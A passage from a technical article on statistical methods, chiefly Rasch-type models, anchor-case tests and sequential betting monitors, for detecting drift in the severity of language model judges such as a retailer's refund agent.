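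The test on real essays is more informative. Ten raters each scored essays by 134 Japanese university students over four days, taking a quarter of the essays each day in random order. Of another five raters, one was told to become stricter each day, one to become more lenient, one to alternate, and two to favour certain scores.

The model recovered all three kinds of drift. The rater who was supposed to become gradually stricter went from −1.19 to −1.06, 0.08 and 0.32. Most of that change came between the second and third days, and the model tracked it. The estimated σⱼ was 0.67 for this rater, 0.33 for the one who became more lenient, 0.72 for the one who alternated, and between 0.10 and 0.37 for the ten ordinary raters.

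No independent record existed of the ordinary raters' true severity. One became more lenient by about 0.46 over three days. Two others became stricter by about 0.18 on the second day, but the typical error in the most similar simulations was around 0.2, so those shifts could easily be noise.

Uto also compared the models on a measure of how well each should predict new scores, where lower is better. Giving each rater a personal set of thresholds τₖ improved the measure from 4,952 to 4,687, and adding the Markov link improved it further to 4,662. Part of the larger improvement came from the two raters instructed to favour certain scores, but thresholds still mattered more than the link when Uto left out all five instructed raters. A language model judge's thresholds could also change, for example if it stopped using the middle score. Its verdicts on particular cases might then change while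 its average severity stayed the same.

### Order within a sequence

Severity can also change within a day or conversation. Rating-order models replace the time period with a case's position in the queue. In the systematic version, severity changes linearly with position, αⱼₛ = αⱼ₀ + γⱼs, where s is the position and γⱼ is the change per case. If γⱼ is −0.01, an agent becomes half a logit more lenient over 50 cases. In the random version, severity rises or falls by a small random amount after each case.

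The identification problem returns if the cases arrive in order of quality, as in Temkit's sorted test. Without other information about those cases, a model could fit the rise in rejections as growing severity. Randomizing the order would avoid this.

Li and colleagues describe a model of random inconsistency in which a rater's severity on each case is αⱼ + ζₙⱼ. The second term varies randomly around zero, with a different spread for each rater.

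In October 2026, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, proposed a more flexible model. For one rater, a simplified form is

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = aₜ(θₙ − bₖ − ηₜ)

where t is now the position in the sequence. The slope aₜ describes how sharply the scores distinguish between strong and weak cases, so it is close to sensitivity. The rater's additional severity at that position is ηₜ, and bₖ collects the remaining effects. The average of ηₜ is ρ times the merit of the previous case. If ρ is positive, a strong case makes the rater stricter on the next one, which is the contrast effect that Chen and colleagues found in language models.

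The slope follows a smooth curve over the sequence, so the model can represent practice or fatigue. An ordinary Rasch model holds the slope constant, so such a change could appear as something else.

In simulations where order mattered, the new model reduced the typical error in case merit from 0.89 to 0.75 compared with a version that ignored order. When merit followed a two-peaked distribution, the error fell from 1.03 to 0.84. The new model did slightly worse when order had no effect. Each comparison used only ten simulated datasets.

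The evidence from real ratings is weaker. Mignemi and colleagues analysed 100 people who each rated ten smells on four qualities. The slope was 14% below its average for the first smell and 10% above it by the eighth or ninth, so people distinguished between smells better with practice. For some raters, the estimated effect of the previous smell was large but uncertain, with intervals that included zero. In an analysis of five examiners of dental students, all the intervals for this effect included zero. The data didn't record the order in which those examiners worked, so the researchers used the order of the data file.

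Despite its name, the model has no term for a steady change in severity. Severity depends on the previous case, and the smooth curve applies only to the slope. The model also uses the previous case's merit rather than the verdict on it, though Yao et al. found that the two can push a language model in opposite directions. Uto's model or a rating-order model captures a gradual shift toward leniency more directly.

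### Testing for a change

An analyst can test whether one agent's severity stayed the same across periods with a statistic that the Council of Europe guide uses to compare raters:

Q = Σ (α̂ₜ − ᾱ)² / SEₜ²

Here α̂ₜ is the estimated severity in period t, SEₜ is its standard error, and ᾱ is the average severity, with more weight on the more precise estimates. If severity has not changed, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of periods minus one.

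Suppose that an agent's severity over four quarters is 0, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.5, each with a standard error of 0.15. Q is 7.6, just below the usual threshold of 7.8, so the change is not significant. But a straight line through the same four estimates falls by 0.18 per quarter with a standard error of 0.067, which is significant. The Q test is sensitive to any difference between quarters, so it is less powerful than the trend test against a steady trend. An analyst should choose between the two tests before seeing the data.

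### What do fit statistics detect?

Fit statistics measure something else: whether individual verdicts are more surprising than the model expects. For each score x, let e be the score that the model expects and w the variance that it expects. The standardized residual is

z = (x − e) / √w

Outfit is the average of z² over an agent's scores. Infit is Σwz² / Σw, which gives more weight to cases where the outcome was uncertain. Both should be about 1. Linacre considers values from 0.5 to 1.5 acceptable, while other researchers prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. Higher values mean erratic scores, and lower values mean scores that vary less than expected.

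Infit and outfit can differ sharply. Suppose an agent judges 19 borderline cases and also approves one clear violation that it had a 4.7% chance of approving. Each borderline verdict has a z² of 1, and the approved violation has one of 20. Outfit is then 1.95, which looks alarming, but infit is only 1.18. A high outfit value may come from a single strange verdict, so someone should read that case before concluding anything about the agent.

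Neither statistic detects drift well. If an agent judges equally borderline cases all year and becomes half a logit more lenient halfway through, the severity estimate from a model that assumes constant severity falls in between. The model predicts 56% approvals all year, when the true rates are 50% and then 62%. Infit is still 1.00, because the individual verdicts vary around the predicted rate as much as the model predicts they would by chance. The drift becomes visible only when the analyst estimates severity separately for each half.

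Jin and Eckes (2022) found that infit had a similar weakness with raters who overuse the middle of the scale. It gave inconsistent results for these raters, and misleading ones when the conditions differed widely in difficulty.

### When only one condition drifts

An agent may become more lenient about evidence of damage while checking identity as strictly as before. To test for this, the analyst adds a term for the combination of condition, agent and period:

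ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼₜ − φᵢⱼₜ − τₖ

The new term, φᵢⱼₜ, is the agent's additional severity on condition i in that period. One common procedure estimates all the other parameters first, then holds them fixed while estimating φᵢⱼₜ. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a t statistic, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are worth investigating.

Differences of this kind between raters are common. In the German essays, 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and scoring condition had absolute t values of at least 2, while chance alone would produce two or three. Raters who were harsh on one aspect of an essay were often lenient on another. These results cover a single period, but the same test works for changes between periods.

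The φ terms are easy to misread because they average zero. Suppose that severity on damage falls by 0.9 logits and severity on identity and eligibility stays the same. With equal amounts of data on each condition, the agent's overall severity falls by 0.3. The φ terms are then −0.6 for damage and +0.3 for each of the other two, as if the agent had become stricter about identity and eligibility. Adding the overall change of −0.3 to each term gives the correct changes of −0.9, 0 and 0.

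The retailer needs a separate score for each condition, because a final verdict of "approve" doesn't show which condition the agent relaxed. It also needs anchor cases that are borderline on each condition. If customers start sending clearer photographs in June, scores for damage will rise while the other scores stay the same, and without anchors the retailer can't distinguish this from leniency on that condition.

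Testing every combination of policy condition and month takes a lot of data. Eight conditions over 12 months make 96 combinations for each agent. Even if nothing changed, four or five of them would probably have t values beyond 2, so a cautious analyst would raise the threshold to about 3.5. The Council of Europe guide repeats Linacre's rule of thumb that a usefully stable estimate needs at least 30 observations. For 96 combinations, that comes to 2,880 anchor scores per agent each year. A retailer that can't collect that many could test only the two or three conditions where leniency would cost the most, or combine months into quarters, though it would then notice changes later.

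## Do Rasch assumptions hold when the raters are language models?

A standard many-facet Rasch model describes each judge with one number, its severity, and treats any other variation in its verdicts as chance. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the model allows judges to differ in how often they pass a student but assumes that all of them can tell good work from bad. Examination boards make that assumption safer by testing markers before they start, but language model judges often start work without such a test.

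### Severity and fit in five studies

In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) had ten models and two certified examiners score writing by American students of Chinese. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine models ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. They placed the models' answers on a scale already built from ratings by 11,143 people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models rate news summaries on four qualities.

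Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven models the same scoring prompt in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They used a graded response model, which is related to the Rasch model and gives each version of the prompt its own thresholds and slope. Sunkavalli's essay audit also included a Rasch analysis.

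| Study | Material | Judges | Severity spread among models | Fit or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 120 texts by 30 students | 10 models, 2 examiners | 1.62 logits | Infit 0.70–1.41 for models, 0.58 and 0.60 for examiners |
| Sunkavalli | 977 Portuguese essays | 12 models | 2.72 logits | Infit 0.11–0.78 |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | 70 comments for severity, 5,990 for other tests | 9 models | 1.09 logits | Thresholds out of order on several questions |
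| Cong and colleagues | 1,600 summaries | 17 models, 8 people | Not reported | Reliability 0.95 for models, 0.86 for people |
| Choi and colleagues | Summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers, images | 7 models | No single severity | Reliability 0.34–0.96 |

In Jiao and colleagues' holistic scores, Gemini 2.0 was the harshest judge at 1.25 logits, and the two examiners were at −0.20 and −0.81. Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) warn in the published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, that the sample is too small to rank the models.

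Sunkavalli's sample was much larger. Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The other ten models also scored them lower than the reference. Resampling the essays put the 219-point spread between 212 and 226, so it depends little on which essays were sampled. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, and they show almost none of the difference in severity.

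On the English essays, the models' average scores spanned 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The highest and lowest of 11 judges will usually differ more than two people do, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times larger. By contrast, in *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of an English language arts assessment, a language model matched the human expert's overall severity.

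Sachdeva and Boudol use "severity" to mean reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so they flagged comments more readily, which the people posting would experience as strictness. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less (severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index).

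The fit results are harder to interpret. Jiao and colleagues took the examiners' low infit as a sign that they overused the middle of the scale, but Jin and Eckes found infit unsuitable for identifying that habit. The examiners' scores may just have been close to what the Rasch model predicted. Sunkavalli's lowest infit was more extreme, at 0.11, which means squared deviations were about a ninth of their expected size. Human raters often misfit too. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), only 12 of 80 people had an infit between 0.5 and 1.5 on all 11 aspects of writing they scored.

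Apart from Sunkavalli's comparison of model versions, these studies don't examine change over time. Jiao and colleagues collected scores over about 18 months, but only because they added new models as companies released them. None of the five studies tests whether a Rasch model can track drift in a single judge's standard.

### Verdicts that hardly vary

The logit scale depends on the agent being inconsistent, because it is estimated from approval rates between 0% and 100%. An agent with no randomness approves every case above its cut-off and denies every case below it, so each case's approval rate is either 0% or 100%.

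Suppose a refund agent judges one anchor case 20 times in January and denies it every time, then approves it all 20 times in June. The log-odds are infinite in both months. A common fix adds half an approval and half a denial to each month's counts, which gives a fall in severity of 7.4 logits. With 200 attempts a month, the same fix gives 12.0 logits. The estimate therefore depends on the number of attempts, and the cut-off may have moved only just far enough to pass that one case. An anchor case that stays on the same side of the cut-off shows no change, even if the cut-off has moved.

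Even when verdicts vary, the sampling temperature affects the unit of measurement. When a model answers with a single word, its log-odds of "approve" over "deny" are inversely proportional to the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore doubles every difference in logits, including a difference in severity between two months.

Sunkavalli found that a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38–100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. At temperature 0, one judge became deterministic, while others still varied somewhat. Average scores differed by at most 9 points out of 1,000 between the two temperatures, so the judges' standards stayed almost the same while much of the randomness disappeared. This is a good reason to report severity in points or approval rates as well as logits, and it means a retailer should keep the temperature fixed between checks.

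### Are repeated calls extra raters?

Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variation in the Portuguese scores shows why it would be a mistake to treat 100 scores from one judge on the same essay as scores from 100 raters.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Overall severity of the judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
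| Particular judge with particular essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Particular judge with particular topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Repeated calls | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Repeating calls to the same judge reduces only the last row. If we count the last four rows as error, a single score has a standard deviation of about 98 points. Averaging 100 calls to the same judge reduces it to 88. Treating those calls as independent raters would give 10, which is far too low. One call to each of 12 different judges would reduce the standard deviation to about 28, provided the judges' errors were independent.

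Choi and colleagues' reliability figures have a similar limitation. They come from giving one model four versions of a prompt at temperature 0, so they mostly measure whether one model's scores are consistent with each other. On image quality, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the models' scores barely correlated with human scores. Choi and colleagues also checked whether small changes in wording altered how tightly each score grouped cases of similar estimated quality, and accepted a variation of up to 10%. GPT-4o met this requirement and had a reliability of at least 0.7 on three of four qualities of summaries, but no model met both requirements everywhere.

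### Earlier answers in the context

A Rasch analysis assumes that verdicts are independent of one another once it has accounted for merit and severity. An agent that handles many cases in one conversation is likely to violate this assumption, since Temkit found that earlier verdicts shift later ones.

The problem also arises within a single response. Sachdeva and Boudol put all ten questions in one prompt, so each model had its earlier answers in context when it produced the later ones. When they reversed the order, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose a more hateful answer, with the odds falling by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. Asking each question in a separate prompt moved MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03 logits, but moved six other models' severity by less than 0.2.

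Essay scores show the same kind of dependence. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges give each of an essay's five scores in a separate call, the typical residual correlation between the scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli attributes the low infit values to such dependence.

Ignoring dependence makes estimates look too precise. If n verdicts have an average leftover correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

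n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent verdicts. With 50 verdicts in one conversation and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to 8.5. The true standard error of the agent's severity would be about 2.4 times the reported one, and an analyst could easily mistake the effect of one conversation for drift.

### Errors that models share

Using several models avoids the problem of repeated calls only if the models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using pairs of answers with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges: five open models, each with two scoring prompts. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so by the same formula the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

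More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. These models come from different companies, so using judges from several providers may not help much, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were much less correlated between strong and weak models. Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three most accurate judges was still more accurate.

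*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers to ambiguous cases, counted as errors because they differ from the official label. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another system's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. But on the datasets with several human raters per case, those raters had been unanimous on only 5 of the 72 errors.

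A Rasch model can't find a shared error by itself. Suppose every judge overestimates the merit of request n by εₙ, perhaps because a forged receipt looks convincing to all of them. Their verdicts then depend on

(θₙ + εₙ) − αⱼ

and the analysis can estimate only the sum θₙ + εₙ. Adding more models that make the same mistake estimates the wrong value more precisely. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses contradictions between a model's answers to detect some shared errors without human labels, but errors that are consistent with each other leave no contradictions to find.

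A panel of models can be reliable and still judge quality differently from people. For Cong and colleagues' summaries, the models' estimates of quality had a reliability of 0.948, compared with 0.859 for the people's. Most of that difference arose because there were more models than people, since 17 people as consistent as the original eight would have reached about 0.93. If unreliability were the only thing lowering the correlation between the models' and people's estimates, it would have been about 0.90, but it was 0.37.

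Part of this gap comes from weak judges among both the humans and the models. When Cong and colleagues compared only the three human experts with the seven largest models, the rank correlation was 0.69. But the two groups still differed in which judgments remained difficult, meaning those where scores stayed far from the Rasch prediction, and the rank correlation for difficulty was only 0.09. The models had particular trouble checking whether a summary matched its source. 75% of these judgments were classed as difficult for the models, compared with 51% for the people.

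Shared errors distort measurements of drift less than measurements of accuracy. When an analyst compares January and June verdicts on the same anchor case, the shared error εₙ cancels, just as merit does, unless a model update has changed it.

### Can one number describe a judge's standard?

In Sunkavalli's Portuguese results, the models seem generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. They scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. But because the essays were grouped by their human scores, regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if a judge were equally severe on all essays. The top group includes essays that a human marker happened to score too generously, and a second marker would usually score them lower.

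The English essays allowed a better test because two people had scored each one independently. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared the models with the second person, whose mistakes did not affect the grouping. The results differed across the four sets of essays.

| Essay set | Median slope from weaker to stronger essays | Score range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
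| Set 1 | −0.72 points | 5 points | Compression in all 11 models |
| Set 2 | No clear pattern | Not compared | No compression |
| Set 7 | −3.28 points | 12 points | Compression in all 11 models |
| Set 8 | +2.04 points | 25 points | The reverse |

Compression therefore occurs on some tasks, but it isn't a general property of language model judges. It may also be consistent with a single severity in logits. In a Rasch model, a change in severity moves borderline cases more than clear ones, so a harsh judge has little room to lower the score of a very weak essay. Sunkavalli measured the slopes in points rather than logits, so some of the compression could come from this limit at the bottom of the scale. Estimating severity separately for weak, middling and strong essays would help to show whether a single severity fits all three.

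There is more direct evidence against assigning each rater a single severity. Jiao and colleagues gave the same 30 students two email-writing tasks. ChatGPT 3.5 was the most lenient of the 12 raters on one task, with an average score of 4.30, and the third harshest on the other, with 3.13. Its overall severity of −0.37 describes neither result well. DeepSeek V3 was more lenient than the average rater on task completion (−0.30) and harsher on language use (0.54).

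Sachdeva and Boudol found that a model's severity on a particular question differed significantly from its overall severity in 30 of 90 combinations of model and question. All nine models were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than their overall severity predicted, but most were less likely to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for genocide. Severity also differed significantly with the group that a comment targeted, in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. For example, all nine models were more likely to flag comments that targeted Muslims.

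The instructions can also change severity. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, the models' severity on the same essays shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A severity estimate from one scoring prompt may not apply to another.

### Which failures can a larger model handle?

Analysts can extend the Rasch model to cover many of these problems, if they have the right data.

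| Problem | Possible adjustment | Does one severity still make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls resemble each other | A term for each pairing of judge and case | Yes |
| Earlier answers affect later ones | Terms for conversation and position, with cases in random order | Yes, for one kind of context |
| Judges skip some scores | Merged scores, or separate thresholds for each judge | Usually |
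| Models share errors | Human reference verdicts | Yes, but agreement doesn't show that it is correct |
| Verdicts never vary | Many different borderline cases instead of repeated calls | As a cut-off, but not reliably in logits |
| Severity differs by condition or type of case | Separate severities | Only as an average |
| Scores don't rise with human scores | None | No |

Skipped scores are easy to overlook. On questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, Sachdeva and Boudol found thresholds in the wrong order, so some middle answers were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question. Cong and colleagues required the thresholds to be in order, so their analysis could not have detected this problem. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* proposes a Rasch model in which a rater's severity can differ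 between scores, and finds that such differences affected who passed and failed.

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. For some image tasks in Choi and colleagues' study, the quality implied by a model's scores levelled off or fell as human scores rose. Such a judge may be assessing something other than what people mean by quality, and adjusting for severity would not correct how it ranks cases.

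A more common problem is that an agent's severity can differ between types of case, which can look like drift when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a refund agent is 0.6 logits too strict on damage claims and 0.4 logits too lenient on late returns. If 40% of the cases are damage claims and the rest are late returns, its average severity is zero. If courier problems raise the share of damage claims to 70%, the average rises to about 0.3 logits, and the agent appears to have become stricter although neither standard has changed. The retailer can avoid this by estimating the two severities separately or by keeping the same mix of claims in every check.

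## How well do anchor cases detect a changed language model judge?

In the simplest check, the judge scores the same anchor cases before and after a suspected change, and an analyst tests whether the average difference in scores could be due to chance. Testing organizations already mix pre-scored answers into human markers' work. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) calls for similar evidence that a language model's scores stay consistent over time.

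### Comparing old and new scores

Let d̄ be the average difference over m anchors and s the standard deviation of the differences. The test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √m)

With 20 anchors, an unchanged judge would produce a value beyond ±2.09 about 5% of the time.

Using the same cases twice makes the test much more precise. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges, s was between 47 and 104 points on the 1,000-point scale, so 20 anchors give a standard error of 11 to 23 points. Based on the audit's variance figures, comparing 20 essays from January with 20 different essays from June would give a standard error of about 43 points, because the essays differ so much.

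Sunkavalli estimated how often this test would have detected the audit's five version changes by repeatedly drawing random sets of essays and averaging three calls for each score. With 20 anchors, the test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, and its false alarm rate was 4–6%. Detecting the smallest change, a 19-point fall between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 anchors. With 20 anchors, 19 points is at most 1.8 standard errors, so the test has roughly a 40% chance of detecting the fall.

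The audit also tested whether a fall in agreement with human scores, measured by weighted kappa, would reveal a changed judge. This detected the largest change, 133 points, only 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50. Unlike the paired test, kappa requires human scores and doesn't show whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient.

The retailer has to save the old scores in advance, because the old version may become unavailable. Sunkavalli rescored 12 fixed essays at intervals to check that each judge was still the same, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available.

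### How many approve-or-deny verdicts?

A yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so a refund agent needs many more of them. Suppose that the approval rate on some anchors moves from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level, the number of verdicts on each occasion must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

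The table applies this to a fall in severity of 0.5 logits, the same change as in the earlier Rasch example.

| Anchor cases | Approved before | Approved after | Verdicts needed on each occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | 4.7% | 7.6% | 1,120 |
| Weak requests | 11.9% | 18.2% | 500 |
| Borderline requests | 50% | 62.2% | 250 |
| Clearly valid requests | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1,760 |

Detecting a change of 0.5 logits in the judge takes four to seven times as many clear anchor cases as borderline ones. Halving the change to 0.25 logits raises the number of borderline cases needed to about 1,000.

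These numbers hold only if the verdicts are independent and all anchors of one kind have the same chance of approval. Judging 25 anchors ten times each also produces 250 verdicts, but a new model version might treat one of those anchors unusually, which would affect all ten of its verdicts. If verdicts on the same anchor have a residual correlation of 0.1, the 250 verdicts provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Using more anchors is therefore better than making more calls per anchor. Each call should start a fresh conversation, since earlier verdicts can influence later ones.

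To find borderline cases, the retailer could call the agent several times on many old requests and keep those with mixed verdicts. It should then measure the starting approval rate with new calls, because some requests will have split evenly by luck and would return to their usual approval rate when run again.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) proved that at temperatures near zero, a small change in a model is also easiest to detect on close calls, where two possible first words are tied. When one word is clearly more likely, the output almost never changes. Their test uses five tied inputs with three calls each. On a benchmark of slightly altered models, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The best other method using only output text scored 0.61 at the same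 cost. In daily checks of 53 commercial services over 23 days, the test found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

An even cheaper method uses the probabilities that some services return with their output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. They estimated the cost at 14 cents per service per year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

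Both methods detect changes in a model, but neither measures its criterion, because a model can change without becoming stricter or more lenient about refunds. The cheap tests would be most useful as a signal to run the anchor cases immediately rather than at the next scheduled check.

### When the average shift misleads

The result of an anchor check depends on which anchors it contains. Zhang and Yang used 48 research proposals as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on these anchors but by 0.11 on 220 other proposals, so the anchors overstated the difference. They understated the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The newer model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the larger set. The two GPT versions made different acceptance decisions on 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the other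 proposals.

The Gemma results show how such errors can arise. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on the weakest third of the larger set and 0.43 standard deviations more lenient on the strongest third. The average shift therefore depends on how many weak and strong proposals the set contains. A retailer that wants a single figure should weight the changes for weak, borderline and strong requests by their share of live cases.

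A check of the average can also miss a judge that has stopped distinguishing between cases. When the newer Mistral model began giving nearly every proposal the same score, its average moved by an unremarkable 0.45 standard deviations. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking for this failure first. The warning signs are that more than half of the anchors receive the same score, or that sound and flawed anchors score too close together. The next check is whether the ranking of the anchors has changed more than it does when one version scores them twice. An analyst should interpret the average shift only after both checks.

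Single calls are noisy, so some proposals would move in or out of the top 30% even if the judge stayed the same. When GPT-5.5 scored the 220 proposals twice, 18% of its top 30% changed. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 27% changed, so only about nine percentage points were due to the new version.

For judges that still distinguished good proposals from bad, 16 to 24 anchors usually led to the same diagnosis as all 48 if they included both sound and flawed proposals. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors without regard to quality, 62% of the draws made it impossible to calculate the gap between sound and flawed proposals. They chose their thresholds after seeing much of the data, but applied them unchanged to the GPT pair and a pair of DeepSeek models. Using the rule, they identified a shift in level in the GPT pair and confirmed it with the larger set. They didn't run the larger check on the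 DeepSeek pair.

### Checking continuously

A retailer that wants to catch a change quickly will test after every new anchor verdict instead of once a month, but repeating an ordinary test this often produces far too many false alarms. Li simulated streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed and ran a z-test on the most recent anchor scores each time a new one arrived. Each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, but 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in the other produced at least one alarm. About 27 independent tests would also have a 75% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

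Li's alternative, from June 2026, is a betting process that an analyst can check at any time. Before monitoring starts, people score a set of anchors, and their scores never change afterwards. The judge then handles live work, but at regular intervals, such as after every fifth item, it also scores one anchor drawn at random. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap for that anchor is

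g = (y − h + 1) / 2

where y is the judge's current score and h is the human score. The gap is 0.5 when they agree and higher when the judge is more generous. The baseline q is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. A judge that has always scored 0.1 below people has a baseline of 0.45, and it causes no alarm as long as it stays that way.

The process keeps two running totals for each quality that the judge scores, both starting at 1. After each anchor, it multiplies the leniency total by 1 + λ(g − q) and the strictness total by 1 + λ(q − g). (Li's text swaps the names of the two directions, but these names match the formulas.) The bet size, λ, depends only on earlier anchors and is roughly their average deviation from the baseline divided by their average squared deviation. It can't be negative, or so large that a total could fall below zero.

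Here is a short example with a baseline of 0.5 and, for simplicity, a constant λ of 1.

| Human score | Judge's score | Gap | Leniency total | Strictness total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 1.406 | 0.656 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.230 | 0.738 |

The judge was more lenient than the human twice, agreed once and was stricter once. The leniency total has risen by 23%, which is very weak evidence.

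An alarm sounds when any total reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of qualities and α is the acceptable chance of ever having a false alarm. With five qualities and an α of 10%, the threshold is 100. If the judge hasn't changed, each multiplier is 1 on average, whatever the bet, so the totals don't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, a total that starts at 1 then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often someone looks. There are ten totals, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same reasoning for a single total, with an alarm at 1/α, in a method for detecting failing runs while they are in progress.

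If every anchor score rose by 0.25, a constant bet of 1 would multiply the leniency total by 1.125 at each anchor, and the total would reach 100 after 40 anchors. With a bet of 2, the largest allowed in this example, it would reach 100 after 21 anchors. With one anchor for every five live items, these delays are 200 and 105 live items.

### Has the judge changed, or the product?

Li designed the method for companies that use a judge to score another system. For example, a retailer might have a judge score its refund agent's conversations. If the scores fall, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter. A second betting process watches the live scores for a fall, and the rule combines the two alarms:

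- If neither process raises an alarm, nothing has drifted.
- If the anchor alarm comes before the live alarm, or no more than W items after it, the judge has changed. An anchor alarm with no live alarm means the same.
- If the live alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the product has changed.

The rule works because a decline in the product can't affect the anchors, whose content and human scores are fixed. If only the product has changed, the chance of wrongly attributing the change to the judge is therefore at most α. There is no such bound on the chance of wrongly attributing a change in the judge to the product. A stricter judge lowers the live scores too, so the rule makes this error if the live alarm comes more than W items before the anchor alarm. When both have changed, the rule reports only the change in the judge, so a real decline in the product can go unnoticed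 until someone has dealt with the judge and checked again.

Li tested the method on 1,498 answers from AI assistants, which people had rated on five qualities, and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts, rated on four. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30% of the live items, and a cheaper Gemini model scored all of them. There were 200 anchors, and one was scored for every five live items. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300.

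One change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most qualities. Another kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. The last artificially lowered every score by 0.25 and added noise. The table shows the streams in which only the judge changed.

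| Change | Material | Average shift, by quality | Judge correctly blamed | Median delay, in live items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Answers | −0.01 to +0.07 | 60 of 60 | 498 |
| New model | Summaries | +0.03 to +0.07 | 50 of 60 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300 | Answers | −0.15 to +0.03 | 57 of 60 | 370 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300 | Summaries | −0.23 to −0.10 | 60 of 60 | 205 |
| Artificial, W = 50 | Answers | −0.25 | 60 of 60 | 120 |
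| Artificial, W = 50 | Summaries | −0.25 | 55 of 60 | 140 |

A delay of 498 live items corresponds to about 100 anchor scores. Two of the 60 alarms for the new model on answers probably came before the change, because Li's comparison of methods reports 97% for the process in that case.

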